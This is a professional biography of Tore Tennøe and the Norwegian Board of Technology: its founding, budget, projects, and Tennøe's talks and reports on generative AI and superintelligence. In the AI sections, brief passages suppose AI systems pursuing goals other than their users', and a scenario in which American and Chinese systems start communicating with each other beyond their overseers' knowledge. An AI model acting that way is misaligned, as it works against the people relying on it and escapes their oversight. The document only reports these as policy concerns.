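# Tore Tennøe, director of the Norwegian Board of Technology: a professional biography

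## How Tennøe came to lead the Norwegian Board of Technology

Tore Tennøe is the director of the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), a public body that advises Norway's parliament, the Storting, and its government on new technology. He has run the Board's Oslo office since 2001, first as acting head, then in a permanent post from January 2003, and at some later point with the title of director. When the Rathenau Instituut, the Board's Dutch counterpart, published its interview with him, *Our foreign partners* (2021), eight people worked in the office, and their subjects that year ranged from vaccine passports to working from home.

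Web searches found no reliable account of Tennøe's education, jobs before 2001 or route into this field. Tennøe's documented career begins at the Board, when it had no permanent staff and did not yet know which city it would be based in.

### Technology assessment and the founding of the Board

Technology assessment studies how a technology could help or harm a society, in order to inform political decisions and public debate. *Evaluering av Teknologirådet* (Langfeldt, Ramberg and Tømte, 2011), an evaluation for the Ministry of Trade and Industry, bases the case for it on the argument that technology concerns far more people than the engineers who build it, because it shapes society and sets the conditions for people's material welfare but can also put people at risk.

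Most people, including politicians, first hear of a new technology once it is already in place. The Board wants to reach them earlier, while they can still encourage, steer or slow it, according to Teknologirådet's annual report, *Årsmelding 2001-2003*. Eivind Osnes, the physicist who then chaired the Board, opened the report with the example of CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, which in 1993 released its rights to the World Wide Web and let anyone use and develop it. Osnes wrote that if CERN had chosen otherwise, the internet might have stayed with a few research groups, the military and public administration, or a handful of companies.

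Some countries leave this work mostly to experts, while others also involve ordinary citizens, a practice known as lay participation. The Danish Board of Technology put great weight on lay participation, and Norwegian politicians had the Danish board in mind when they took the first step in 1996. The Storting was then considering a report on information technology from a committee of state secretaries, the deputies to government ministers. It asked its Presidium, the members who preside over its business, to look into a Norwegian equivalent.

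A minority of the Presidium wanted the Board to be independent of the government. The majority pointed out that very few public bodies answer to the Storting and passed the matter to the government, and the Storting followed the majority. The King in Council, in practice the government, appointed the first members on 30 April 1999. Tennøe later told the Rathenau Instituut that the Board had looked to the Dutch as well as the Danes when it was starting out. Langfeldt and colleagues mention only the Danish model in their account of the Storting's discussions.

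The Board has two parts. Under the statutes, the council consists of the Board's 15 members, whom the government appoints for up to four years and may reappoint once. Members of the Storting cannot sit on it, on the principle that "one should not give advice to oneself", as EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* puts it. One member who won a seat in the Storting in 2009 left the council that year. The council sets its own agenda and meets only occasionally. Teknologirådet reported five meetings in 2005.

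Tennøe leads the secretariat, the Board's permanent staff. Project ideas come from council members, politicians, companies and the public, and the secretariat screens them against fixed criteria, such as importance, timing and who would receive the advice. The council then chooses the projects, settles the method and considers candidates for the working group, which includes one or two council members and a project manager from the secretariat. Tennøe therefore does not decide what the Board studies, but Tennøe's staff prepare the choices and join the discussion. Langfeldt and colleagues noted that the staff bring more experience to the discussion than the council does and present a united view.

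The Board has an unusual legal position. Its main audience is the Storting, but its only formal tie to the Storting is a duty in the statutes to pass on results. The Ministry of Trade and Industry (since renamed) funds the Board and handles appointments. The Research Council of Norway supervises the Board to give it some independence from the ministry, and the official register of organisations lists it as one of the Research Council's sub-units. These arrangements don't prevent a government from reorganising the Board, as one tried to do in 2000.

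### The Trondheim plan and the hiring freeze

In the Board's first year, NENT, the national research ethics committee for science and technology, served as its temporary secretariat while the council discussed strategy and methods and planned its projects. Jasund's early article *The Norwegian Board of Technology* described 12 members and a "secretariat under construction" in the centre of Oslo, sharing premises with the ethics committees and the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board.

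In 2000 a new government under Jens Stoltenberg took the Board away from the Ministry of Church, Education and Research and gave it to the Ministry of Trade and Industry. The transfer took effect on 1 July. (Langfeldt and colleagues put the change of funding on 1 June in one passage, but they use 1 July elsewhere, and so does the Storting committee that later reviewed the affair.)

The new ministry wanted changes, and on 17 November 2000 the government rewrote the Board's statutes. Under the 1999 text, the council's task had been to assess technological development and promote public debate. Now it was also to take a position on the opportunities in new technology and propose measures. At the same time the government moved to relocate the secretariat to Trondheim, some 400 kilometres north of Oslo. Teknologirådet later described this as a proposal. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kirke-, utdannings-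 og forskningskomiteen om Teknologirådet*, the committee's report on the matter, describes it as a royal resolution, which would make it a formal decision. Either way, the Board could not build up a permanent staff until any move was complete.

Within four weeks, on 12 December 2000, the Storting asked the government to bring the mandate, the statutes and the secretariat's function back to it as a separate case. The committee majority recalled that the previous government, under Kjell Magne Bondevik, had meant to house the Board with the research ethics committees.

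The government responded with a white paper, Nærings- og handelsdepartementet's *Teknologirådet* (2002). Its title page is dated 8 March 2002, which is surely more reliable than the November 2001 date given by Teknologirådet in a passage that Langfeldt and colleagues reprint. By 8 March the Board had waited nearly fifteen months. Bondevik was back in office, and the new government proposed leaving the secretariat where it was.

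In its report of 25 April 2002, the Storting's education and research committee stressed that a society should make its technological choices openly and democratically, and pointed to the Board's use of open hearings and lay conferences. It also noted that the EU and most of the larger European countries had similar bodies. On 30 April 2002, three years to the day after the first appointments, the Storting agreed, and the secretariat would stay in Oslo.

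The trade ministry still got some of what it wanted. The Storting accepted the new emphasis on opportunities and foresight, as well as five new council members with backgrounds in technology or natural science. Foresight usually means looking 15 to 20 years ahead, often at technologies that barely exist, whereas traditional technology assessment deals with technologies that people mostly know already.

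### Two years as acting head

Tennøe joined Teknologirådet in 2001. Its list of secretariat heads includes both him and Kjetil Jåsund for that year. Jåsund appears as acting head in 2001 only, while Tennøe's entry has no end date. Jåsund probably came first, because he is in all likelihood the Jasund who wrote about the Board while its secretariat was still being set up, but the list would fit equally well if he had briefly stood in for Tennøe.

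Nobody in the office, including Tennøe, had a permanent job. Langfeldt and colleagues count eight temporary staff across 2001–2003. The Board's grant for 2002 was NOK 6.1 million, but the state took back roughly NOK 1.5 million of it because the Board had not spent all its funds from that year and the year before. The hiring freeze probably explains the unspent money, though this is an inference.

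The work continued regardless, and Tennøe did a fair amount of it personally, including leading the project on mobile phones and health. The number of mobile phones in Norway had grown from two hundred thousand in 1990 to almost four million in 2002, and newspapers kept reporting on possible dangers. Olav Gunnar Ballo, a Socialist Left member of the Storting, suggested the topic at one of the Board's open idea sessions. The Board asked two researchers at the physics department of NTNU, the university in Trondheim, to summarize the evidence. They found no scientific basis so far for calling mobile phones harmful. A mild fever or a jog warms the brain more than a phone call does. The Board still recommended caution and more research, partly because many users were young.

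Tennøe also sat on the working groups for digital networks, for road traffic in 2020 and for stem cells. The stem cell project drew the most attention. In November 2001 the Board and the Biotechnology Advisory Board held a lay conference on stem cells and therapeutic cloning (cloning an embryo to obtain cells for treatment rather than to produce a child).

The organisers of a lay conference normally recruit a panel of 14 to 16 people of different ages, occupations and home towns, through newspaper advertisements or by drawing names from the population register. Over two weekends the panel learns about the subject and writes its own questions. In the public part that follows, experts answer the questions on the first day, and the panel presses them on whatever is still unclear on the second. The panel then withdraws to write its conclusions, which it presents to the press.

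This panel would have allowed research on stem cells from aborted foetuses, under certain conditions, and on fertilised eggs left over from IVF. It rejected both therapeutic and reproductive cloning. The health minister and members of the Storting's social affairs committee received the advice in person. The government and the Storting referred to it while revising the Biotechnology Act, but chose stricter rules than the panel had recommended. The event was more successful at attracting publicity, and the Board counted 138 newspaper articles, 29 radio items and 23 television items in a single month.

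The conference took place about five months before the Storting settled the Board's future, and the committee singled out lay conferences, among other things, in the Board's favour. The acting head's programme plausibly helped the case for keeping the Board as it was. However, there is no direct evidence that it did, and the Board had run or inherited other lay conferences, on genetically modified food and on older people and computers.

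In the same period, Tennøe began representing the Board abroad at the yearly conferences of EPTA, the European network of bodies that do this work for parliaments. The subject in London in 2002 was the Board's workshop on road traffic, and in Switzerland in 2003 it was stem cells.

### From acting head to director

In January 2003, eight months after the Storting's decision, Tennøe moved from acting head into the secretariat's first permanent post. Others followed that autumn, including an administrative officer, a project manager and a head of information (Teknologirådet, *Årsmelding 2004*, 2005). According to the report, these hires let the office plan further ahead than one temporary contract at a time.

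No known account explains how the Board filled the director's job, including whether the job was advertised, whether there were other candidates and who made the choice.

The title of director came later than the job. In the Board's early annual reports Tennøe is *sekretariatsleder*, head of secretariat.

| Date | Tennøe's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to January 2003 | Acting head of secretariat | Teknologirådet |
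| From January 2003 | Head of secretariat, permanent post | Teknologirådet |
| 2004 | Head of secretariat | Teknologirådet |
| 2005 | Head of secretariat | Teknologirådet |
| September 2011 | Director | Langfeldt and colleagues |
| October 2012 | Director | EPTA |
| June 2021 | Director "since 2001" | Rathenau Instituut |

The Rathenau Instituut's version is therefore right about who ran the office but imprecise about the title. The title changed sometime between the annual report for 2005 and September 2011, and it is unclear whether Tennøe's duties changed with it.

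By late 2026, Tennøe had led the office for about 25 years counting from 2001, or almost 24 counting from the permanent appointment. Tennøe had held the title of director for at least 15 and at most about 21 of those years.

Council members, by comparison, can serve at most eight years. Tennøe has worked with at least four council chairs: Osnes until the end of 2006, Ingvild Myhre from 2007, Siri Hatlen from 2012, and Sverre Gotaas, whom the Norwegian Board of Technology's *The council and council members* lists as chair of the council that took office in November 2020.

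## Running the office: advice to parliament on a small budget

The council chooses the projects, and Tennøe's secretariat does most of the work on them. Its staff develop each project from a loose idea into a published report, then take the findings to politicians and the press.

### From idea to report

From 2004 the secretariat ran an open call for project ideas every second year. The 2010 round brought in 74 proposals, and the council adopted nine projects, according to a 2011 evaluation by Langfeldt and colleagues. In the previous three rounds, more than half the proposals came from outside the Board. A project often combines several proposals, so it can be hard to say whose idea it was.

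By 2024 the council wanted projects to meet a current need in society, have technology as an important component, and give the Board a chance to contribute something distinctive, according to the annual report for 2024 (Teknologirådet, 2025).

The secretariat recruits an expert group for almost every project. Experience counts as expertise, so a group might include a disabled person as well as a professor. The group usually meets four to six times over four to twelve months. The secretariat leads the meetings and writes the report, and the experts comment on drafts. Both the staff and the experts defended this arrangement to the evaluators, saying that the staff know the readers best. Much of the work is finding wording that everyone can accept, and experts praised the staff for doing so even where they had not expected agreement. The council cannot overrule an expert group because it dislikes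 the conclusions.

The Board's work on online health services went through all these stages. The staff surveyed what people wanted from such services, held focus groups with patients' associations and gave the results to the experts as a starting point. One proposal was that all patients should have electronic access to their own medical records. The Storting endorsed this in spring 2013, and Teknologirådet (2014) listed it among the ideas the Board had launched first.

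The Board's communication strategy for 2011 ranked the Storting first among its audiences, the media second and the government third. The staff write short briefings for Storting members, speak at committee hearings and respond to government consultations (32 times between 2003 and 2010). They have also had regular access to members since 2014, when a number of them set up a cross-party technology group and the Board became its permanent secretariat. Tennøe attends meetings of the group's board. Every January the staff present a few technology trends to the group, which uses them to pick subjects for the year. The Board draws on the same list for its own projects.

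### The web-tracking study

In the 2021 interview with the Rathenau Instituut, Tennøe's example of the Board's work was a check on how public-sector websites in Norway helped Google and Facebook track visitors. The websites used free tools from the companies, such as Google Analytics, which counts visitors for the website's owner and sends data about them to Google. Teknologirådet's *Commercial tracking in the public sector* (2021) came out of a wider project on democracy and new technology. The idea probably appealed to the council because technology was central to the problem and the advice had an obvious recipient, since public bodies choose their own web tools.

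In its publication list, Teknologirådet objects to the practice on democratic grounds because citizens cannot opt out of this kind of surveillance. Someone who dislikes a shop's website can go to another shop, but there is only one tax office. Teknologirådet also objects on competition grounds because the data strengthen companies that already dominate the market.

Tennøe called the study "action research", meaning that the Board reported to the public through the media as well as to the government. The study made headlines in Norway's largest newspaper. Tennøe then presented the findings at a Norwegian Data Protection Authority conference on whether the public sector depends too much on big technology companies. According to Søe and Tranberg's *Tech Advisor to Norway*, he said that the public sector has a special responsibility towards citizens, that the practice was "most likely illegal",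 and that public bodies could end it through legislation and purchasing.

In March 2022 Tennøe spoke about commercial tracking again, at a workshop with speakers from Save the Children, a trade union and the University of Oslo, among others. The talks appear in *Norsk oppgjør med teknogigantene* (2022), a report from Forbrukerrådet, Norway's consumer council. As late as 2024 the weekly newspaper *Dag og Tid* ran an interview about a tracking report by the Board, presumably this one.

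The study got plenty of attention, but it is harder to say whether it changed many websites. The Board is fairly modest about such effects in general, and acknowledged in its annual report for 2024 that its influence on practical politics is difficult to measure and that political decisions always have many sources.

### The 2011 evaluation

NIFU, a Norwegian research institute, won a public tender to carry out the first evaluation of the Board. Langfeldt and colleagues reviewed its annual reports, accounts, council minutes and strategy papers, and asked the Board to assess itself in writing. They interviewed 39 people, searched a database of nearly a hundred printed news outlets and compared the Board with the Danish Board of Technology and the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future.

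Sixteen of the evaluation's 39 informants belonged to the Board or had recently led it: Tennøe, six of the staff, seven council members, the chair and the previous chair. Fourteen informants were on a list of names that the Board had supplied. The evaluation's five-member reference group included Kjetil Kolsrud Jåsund of the trade ministry, very likely the same person as the Board's former acting head. The interviews also covered four Storting members and several outside bodies. The Board's connections to the evaluation are a reason to discount the praise a little and to take the criticism seriously, though they do not make the findings wrong.

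Informants rated the secretariat highly for competence, credibility and contacts, and for putting subjects on the political agenda early. One called it "a tiny unit with a big effect". Outsiders especially praised the nanotechnology project, in which the Board set out the opportunities and risks before the media took an interest. They thought this had helped stop myths about the technology from taking hold.

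The criticism was mostly about method. Under its statutes, the Board must emphasise methods that draw on ordinary people's judgement, but it had held its last lay conference in 2003. In all, it had organised three lay conferences and two citizens' panels, a simpler version, all in projects that began by 2005. The main later exception was a citizens' summit on global warming in 2009, when 95 people aged 18 to 81 took part in Norway's share of an event held in 38 countries. The Board had also used scenario workshops, in which participants discuss several possible futures, in only five projects since 2001.

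Langfeldt and colleagues attribute this mainly to money. Lay conferences and scenario workshops are expensive and take a lot of staff time, and the Board had a broad mandate, an income of 8.6 million kroner in 2010 and staff equivalent to 9.2 full-time posts. That explanation seems right but incomplete. Over the same years the Board went, by a rough count, from five projects at a time to 17, and it could have run fewer projects and involved more citizens. The evaluators advised the Board to consider whether it wanted a few large projects or many small ones.

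### Citizens and scenarios after 2011

The grant rose from 7 million kroner in 2012 to 8 million in 2013, and the Board reported that it had taken several steps in response to the evaluation. Lay participation returned, though for a long time mainly through projects that the Board shared with others. In February 2014 it held a citizens' summit in Oslo on privacy, security and surveillance, probably as part of SurPRISE, a European research project on the same subject. It later joined CIMULACT, which collected citizens' visions of the future in 30 European countries to inform EU research policy. In November 2023 it gathered citizens for an evening to discuss ways of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The meeting was part of a project that also covered France and the United Arab Emirates and was owned by Carbon Gap, a non-profit organisation.

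In 2024 the Board set up its own 29-member citizens' panel for a series on artificial intelligence. The panel took part in two workshops that autumn, one on election campaigns and one on public services, and 26 people attended the second. The workshops demanded much less of participants than the old lay conferences, which included two weekends of preparation. A workshop can show what people think after a short introduction to a subject, but it gives them less chance to learn where experts disagree or to change their minds.

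The Board's publications include scenarios for health and care in 2030, a scenario project on dementia care in 2035 and a 2025 guide to foresight methods for policymakers.

### "Don't be boring"

Tennøe told the Rathenau Instituut that the quality and timing of the Board's work are essential to its influence. Asked what the Dutch could learn from the Norwegians, he said that the Board was good at "actionable advice". It tries to specify who needs to do what, who should take the lead and what the effect will be, whereas a lot of advice on technology is so general that it would fit almost any study.

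Tennøe compared this kind of advice to a gift that the receiver did not know they wanted. The staff have to make the gift, wrap it and explain why it matters now. His slogan is "don't be boring!" The presentation can be bold and outspoken even when the work itself is subtle and academic.

The tracking study fits the description well, with its blunt verdict and its instructions for public bodies. But such advice is much easier to give when the Board is unanimous, and Langfeldt and colleagues had asked whether it always should be. Some of their informants thought the Board owed its credibility and influence to unanimous recommendations. Others pointed out that people often disagree about technology, and the Board could sometimes do more for public debate by setting out the opposing views. They worried that members with unusual opinions would keep quiet, or that the council would avoid subjects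 that divided it. The Board knew that disagreement in the council can be a sign of a good project, but such a project could still be passed over when the council had dozens of proposals and room for only a few.

At least once, the Board has set out arguments for and against several options. It did so in the second of two reports from its work on carbon funds in 2010 and 2011, which dealt with a fund for cutting emissions. The first report, on a fund for climate technology, made recommendations that the whole expert group backed. A list of arguments makes a worse headline than "most likely illegal", but it may well be more useful to a politician who has to choose between the options.

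In the interview Tennøe explained how to present a conclusion, but not what to do when the experts or the council cannot reach one. The statutes partly support his approach, since they require the Board to take positions and propose measures, but they also require it to promote public debate. Langfeldt and colleagues noted that a politically neutral body does not have to be neutral on every issue. However, a bold recommendation can start a debate while hiding the arguments that came before it. The evaluators advised the Board to consider how far "taking a position" means speaking with one voice, which is the approach Tennøe leans towards, judging by the interview.

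### Money, staff and the council

Nearly all the Board's money now comes from a single state grant. At the time of the evaluation, the grant came without instructions on how to spend it, which protected the Board's independence but left nobody clearly responsible for arguing for a larger one. Going through the ministry or the Research Council had not proved a good way to seek the increases the Board wanted. Nobody Langfeldt and colleagues interviewed could suggest a model that would secure both independence and a proper discussion of the budget.

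When the government raised the grant for 2009, it also said it would ask the Board to assess technology's potential for innovation and value creation. The Board said the Storting should decide any change to its mandate. The ministry replied that it had only been explaining its own interests, and the evaluators did not find that the wording had made any practical difference.

| Year | State grant (NOK million) | Total income (NOK million) | Staff | Source |
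|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.1 | No permanent staff | Langfeldt and colleagues |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 full-time equivalents | Langfeldt and colleagues |
| 2013 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9 on average | Teknologirådet |
| 2024 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 8 permanent | Teknologirådet |

These figures ignore inflation. The grant would have needed to be 7.5 million kroner in 2010 to keep its 2000 value, so it had fallen in real terms. Meanwhile, salaries grew from 35 per cent of the budget in 2001 to 60 per cent in 2010. In 2024 staff costs were 68 per cent of all spending, which leaves little money for projects as expensive as a lay conference.

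Outside project funding made up about 19 per cent of the Board's income in 2010. (Langfeldt and colleagues give 23 per cent in their text, which is its size relative to the grant.) The Board accepted such money only for subjects that the council had already chosen, and it refused pure commissions. By 2024 this funding had fallen to 61,489 kroner, less than half a per cent of total income, and the Board wrote that it would need at least one new externally funded project.

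An office this small also has trouble covering unexpected costs. In 2013 the pension premium rose from 3.38 to 23.12 per cent, the Board had to move offices, and it ended the year with a deficit of 0.6 million kroner. In 2024 it spent 14.9 million kroner against an income of 13.1 million, mainly because of maintenance work on the office and the cost of chairing EPTA. Its reserves fell from 2.1 million kroner to 0.3 million, too little to cover another deficit of that size.

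The annual report for 2024 is a better guide to the council than the Board's English pages, one of which lists the members appointed in November 2020, whose term ended in November 2024. The government appointed a new council from 1 January 2025, with eight new members and seven from the old one, and Sverre Gotaas stayed on as chair. The Board apparently had no sitting council for some weeks in between. During that time, Tennøe's office launched a report, held the second citizens' workshop and ran a meeting of the Storting's technology group.

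## Lectures, panels and advisory roles, and what Tennøe says about AI

Tennøe's public speaking is much harder to trace than the Board's publications. His confirmed appearances are the EPTA conferences of 2002 and 2003, two talks on commercial tracking, and a 2024 lecture on generative AI at the University of Oslo. He has very likely given many more talks in his 25 years as director. The Board's staff speak at committee hearings in the Storting, but no known source identifies Tennøe as the speaker. He also has no confirmed seat on a government committee, an outside advisory board or a jury.

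### Chairing EPTA in 2024

Norway held the EPTA chair in 2024, according to the Board's annual report for that year. EPTA's profile of the Board, *Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet)*, doesn't mention this, but it still lists Siri Hatlen as chair of the council, so it is several years out of date.

The network's joint report for 2023 dealt with generative AI, and its 2024 report with AI and democracy. According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, nineteen member organisations contributed to the 2024 report, which offers parliaments policy examples and recommendations. In May 2024 the directors of the member institutions met on Svalbard for a workshop on using generative AI in their own assessments. The Board lists a second workshop that October, at a meeting in Copenhagen for the network's practitioners.

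Tennøe was presumably on Svalbard, as one of the directors and as head of the office running the chair. No known source describes what Tennøe did there or how much of the year's programme was Tennøe's idea.

### The University of Oslo lecture

The slides from Tennøe's 2024 lecture, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor*, are the best evidence of his own views on AI. He asked whether generative AI and the public sector are a good match. Most points on the slides are only a few words long, so readers have to infer some of the reasoning.

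Tennøe's case for using AI starts with a shortage of people. He says Norway will have twice as many people over 80 by 2040. Under the heading "Finally productivity?" he listed two more figures without a reference: 1.5 per cent, and 155,000 full-time equivalents in the public sector. The 155,000 cannot be 1.5 per cent of the public-sector workforce, because that workforce would then exceed ten million full-time posts, and Norway has fewer than six million inhabitants.

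The 1.5 per cent makes more sense as yearly productivity growth. If public sector productivity grew at that rate from 2024 to 2040, the same services would need about 21 per cent fewer people. 155,000 is 21 per cent of roughly 730,000, which is a believable size for Norway's public sector workforce. This is only a reconstruction, and even if it is right, the 1.5 per cent would be an assumption about what AI can do rather than a measurement.

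Tennøe also credited the consulting firm BCG with the finding that AI makes work 25 per cent faster and 40 per cent better. The slide has no reference here either, but the numbers match a well-known 2023 experiment in which several hundred of the firm's consultants did typical consulting tasks with or without the language model GPT-4. The researchers expected the model to handle those tasks well. On another task, which they expected to be beyond it, consultants who used the model got the right answer less often than those who did not. The 25 and 40 per cent figures therefore apply to tasks that suit the model, and a welfare office may have fewer of those than a consulting firm.

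Tennøe suggested that AI could write reports and minutes, and give public bodies "talking archives", presumably records that staff can question in ordinary language. It could also support decisions so that more people can make expert assessments, which the slide illustrates with an arrow from nurses to doctors. Tennøe also thought AI could make services easier to use, and suggested a "benefits bot".

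Tennøe first warned that generative AI is unreliable. It hallucinates, meaning that it produces false statements that sound true, and it has no concept of truth. He added that AI can be unpredictable and can have goals and values other than ours, which researchers call the alignment problem. This is the more serious warning, because a system that pursues its own goals could work against the people who rely on it. The slides contain no example of this, and it is unclear how much time Tennøe spent on it.

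AI can also discriminate, because it learns from historical data, and those data are not Norwegian. The last warning is that a citizen who loses a benefit is entitled to know why, which is difficult to explain if, as Tennøe put it, nobody fully understands how AI works. Tennøe also noted that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is "closed".

Tennøe's first proposal was to "embrace" the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Norway is outside the EU but takes over much of its market law through the European Economic Area. The act places strict requirements on high-risk uses, and Tennøe listed education, welfare services, working life, the justice system and migration among them. Public bodies would have to keep a human in charge, log how they use the system and assess the risk of harm. The benefits bot, one of the lecture's most attractive ideas, would presumably count as a welfare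 service and face these requirements too.

Tennøe also wanted an incubator for AI in the public sector. It would develop applications that many agencies could share, such as one that summarises responses to public consultations, and help agencies agree on how much uncertainty and risk to accept. Tennøe asked when the bot at NAV, the labour and welfare administration, would be reliable enough, but did not answer this in the slides. Tennøe thought Norway should also build its own infrastructure, with access to good data, computing power and quality-assured language models. This would partly address the complaints about foreign data and closed companies.

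Finally, Tennøe asked the audience to be "the human in the loop", the person who checks the machine's work and takes responsibility for it. This is hard to reconcile with the arrow from nurses to doctors. Such a system is attractive because it lets someone with less training do the job, but that person is also less likely to notice when the system is wrong. Tennøe may well have addressed this when speaking.

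The last slide refers to a report on the Board's website, probably *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, published the same year. In that report the Board wrote, in its own name, that AI is becoming more powerful but also harder to understand and control. It expected generative AI to affect knowledge workers and creative professions, whereas earlier information technology had mainly changed manual and rule-based work.

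That autumn, the Board put some of the same questions to randomly selected citizens at its workshop on public services. The examples in the Board's *Citizen Workshop* include having a child, needing help with mental health and looking for a job.

### Generative AI in the Board's own office

The Board also tested whether AI could speed up its own work. In spring 2025 the staff began systematically trying out assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at every stage, from spotting a trend to publicising a finished report, and logged the results. The Board presented its findings so far at a technology assessment conference in Vienna in June. By autumn the trial had covered 35 tasks, including mapping experts and stakeholders, developing scenarios and running "virtual expert groups".

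Project managers gave their own assessments of how much time the tools took or saved and whether the results were reliable, relevant and legitimate. They found AI useful for testing ideas early in a project and for well-defined jobs such as summaries, translation and meeting notes. According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, it did less for productivity, relevance and overall quality than they had expected. The Board also noted that studies elsewhere had so far documented only limited productivity gains.

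This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since a handful of people were judging their own work. It was also already dated when the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (2026) came out in May, at least half a year after the tests, and the Board called the findings preliminary because the models were changing so fast. But an office that writes reports and takes minutes is close to what Tennøe had in mind in Oslo, and its experience is a reason not to expect the 25 and 40 per cent to carry over directly.

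### The AGI forecast and the missing scenarios

The Norwegian Board of Technology published *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* in March 2025. The first trend was AI that "learns to think before it speaks". The Board told the Storting that systems able to reason, plan and act were developing so rapidly that AGI "may be just a few years away". Another trend was a growing split over regulation, with the EU giving priority to online safety and secure AI while the United States abandoned regulation in pursuit of technological dominance. Norway was about to adopt the AI Act, as Tennøe had urged, and would be siding with the EU by doing so.

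Two months later the Board started *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*, a project on what AGI could mean for Norway. It was due to run from May 2025 to October 2026. The project description is more cautious than the trend report. The Board wrote that some experts believe AGI is only a few years away, while others think it still requires significant scientific breakthroughs. It argued that Norway should prepare in either case.

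The project was to produce a working definition of AGI, a short report and scenarios for Norwegian society, possibly covering research, healthcare, public administration and national security. The Board planned to use an expert group, open discussions and scenario workshops with stakeholders and citizens, which would have been a return to methods it had rarely used. There are no known results. The Board's English publication list had no report from the project on 27 November 2026, about a month after the planned end, though the report may be late.

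The AI trend in the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Tech Trends for the Storting 2026* (2026) was chatbots that people use as best friends, therapists and romantic partners, with children and young people among the heaviest users. The report did not feature AGI either, but the Board picks only five trends a year and the project was still running, so the omission doesn't mean the Board had changed its mind about AGI.

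### Superintelligence and human rights

In December 2025 the Board published scenarios about very advanced AI as part of a different project. Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) examined superintelligence, which they defined as machine intelligence beyond the human level. NIM is Norway's national human rights institution, and the two bodies had now written a report together four years in a row. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* lists five project leaders, and Tennøe is not among them.

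The argument rests on human rights law, under which states have duties, citizens have rights, and companies are mostly not bound directly. A superintelligent system would be neither a state nor a citizen, so its effect on people's rights would depend heavily on who controlled it. The four scenarios, all set in 2030, differ in who controls the system.

In one scenario, American and Chinese companies are in control. Norway buys their services, waiting lists for health care get shorter and energy use falls. But the companies supply the systems without guarantees and allow little inspection, and Norwegian courts have no jurisdiction over them. The EU has weakened the AI Act under trade pressure, so the law that Tennøe recommended in 2024 no longer offers much protection.

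In another, states are in control, and Norway has used part of its oil fund to set up a national AI company. Public services improve, but the state also becomes better able to watch its citizens. Norway has an AI regulator and an ethics council, yet people find it increasingly hard to overrule the system's recommendations, and the human still in the loop has little real influence.

In the third scenario, American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their countries' systems have started communicating with each other. This frightens the great powers into creating a global control body. They agree to partly roll back the most advanced models and to ban systems from changing their own code or taking control of military capabilities without human involvement. Human rights fare best in this scenario, although they vary a lot between regions. In the last scenario, nobody is in control.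 Universities, criminals and intelligence services all run their own systems, and a model that finds an antibiotic and saves millions of lives also helps people make resistant bacteria.

Teknologirådet and NIM did not recommend any one scenario. They concluded that rights need an actor that the law can hold responsible, which favours states over companies. But they also concluded that a state with superintelligence could become too powerful for its own democracy. They considered international cooperation increasingly important because countries probably could not regulate such systems alone.

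All four scenarios assume, as a premise rather than a forecast, that superintelligence arrives by 2030. The report cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who put the chance of machines outperforming humans at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. It contrasts writers who expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity with others who see AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, and it argues that both companies and critics use hype for their own purposes. It makes at least one mistake, merging the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause with a separate statement that year on the risk of extinction.

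Tennøe's contribution is the foreword, which he signed with Kai Spurkland, the director of NIM. They described the responsible development and use of powerful AI as a pressing democratic challenge that calls for insight into the technology, political action and strong protection of fundamental rights. They also warned that superintelligence could worsen geopolitical tensions. The foreword deals more with who has power over the technology than the lecture, in which Tennøe mostly discussed whether public bodies could trust their tools. Some of that difference surely comes from the report's subject and from its co-author, an institution led by a human rights lawyer.

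Tennøe's stated position on regulation is fairly clear: strict rules for high-risk uses, human oversight and a more active state. Tennøe's position on AGI is much less clear. The forecast of "a few years" is the Board's, and Tennøe is not known to have personally estimated when AGI will arrive or how likely people are to lose control of it. The only article from this period under Tennøe's name alone, in *Norge trenger teknologiråd* (Tennøe, 2026), is about data centres.

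## The October 2026 dispute over data centres and the Board's existence

Tennøe wrote the article on data centres to defend the Board against Stein Jacob Frisch's call to abolish it. Frisch, a partner in the PR firm Frisch AS, had worked closely with data-centre companies for eight years. In *Teknologirådet bør legges ned*, published on the technology news site Digi.no on 26 October 2026, Frisch (2026) argued that the Board should close before it damaged Norway's industrial future. His main evidence was a report on data centres that the Board had released about three weeks earlier. Tennøe replied on the same site on 30 October.

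### The report

The report, *Datasentre i Norge – vurderinger av samfunnsnytte* ("Data centres in Norway: assessments of public benefit"), deals with a shortage of grid capacity. Companies like to build data centres in Norway because power is cheap and renewable and the climate is cold. But a large data centre needs a grid connection, and there is not enough capacity for everyone who wants one.

Statnett, the state company that runs the national grid, reserves capacity for the most mature projects, and the rest wait in a queue. Tennøe explained in the reply that data centres do well under this rule because their owners have capital and can build quickly. The rule takes no account of what a data centre is for, so one that holds critical public data has no priority over one that streams entertainment.

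When the Board's project began in September 2025, data centres held 3.2 gigawatts of reserved capacity, 40 per cent of the total, according to Teknologirådet's *Datasentre i Norge*. A year later they held 4.2 gigawatts, and their part of the queue had doubled from 4.3 to about 8.8 gigawatts. For their share of reserved capacity, Bredin and Løndal (2026), in *Ny rapport*, quoted a figure of about 47 per cent from a draft of the Board's report, whereas Tennøe wrote in October that it was over 50 per cent of the capacity reserved up to 2035. Data centres already on the grid have less than one gigawatt between them.

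The Board's expert group did not oppose data centres. It wanted Norway to choose between them, and it assessed four kinds of public benefit:

- value creation, both local and national
- help for the energy system, such as surplus heat and reserve power
- use of land and water
- strategic capacity and digital sovereignty, meaning Norwegian control over important data and computing power

In NHH's *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026), Øivind A. Nilsen, an economist in the group, asked whether two 100-megawatt projects should get equal treatment if one creates few jobs and the other provides important AI capacity.

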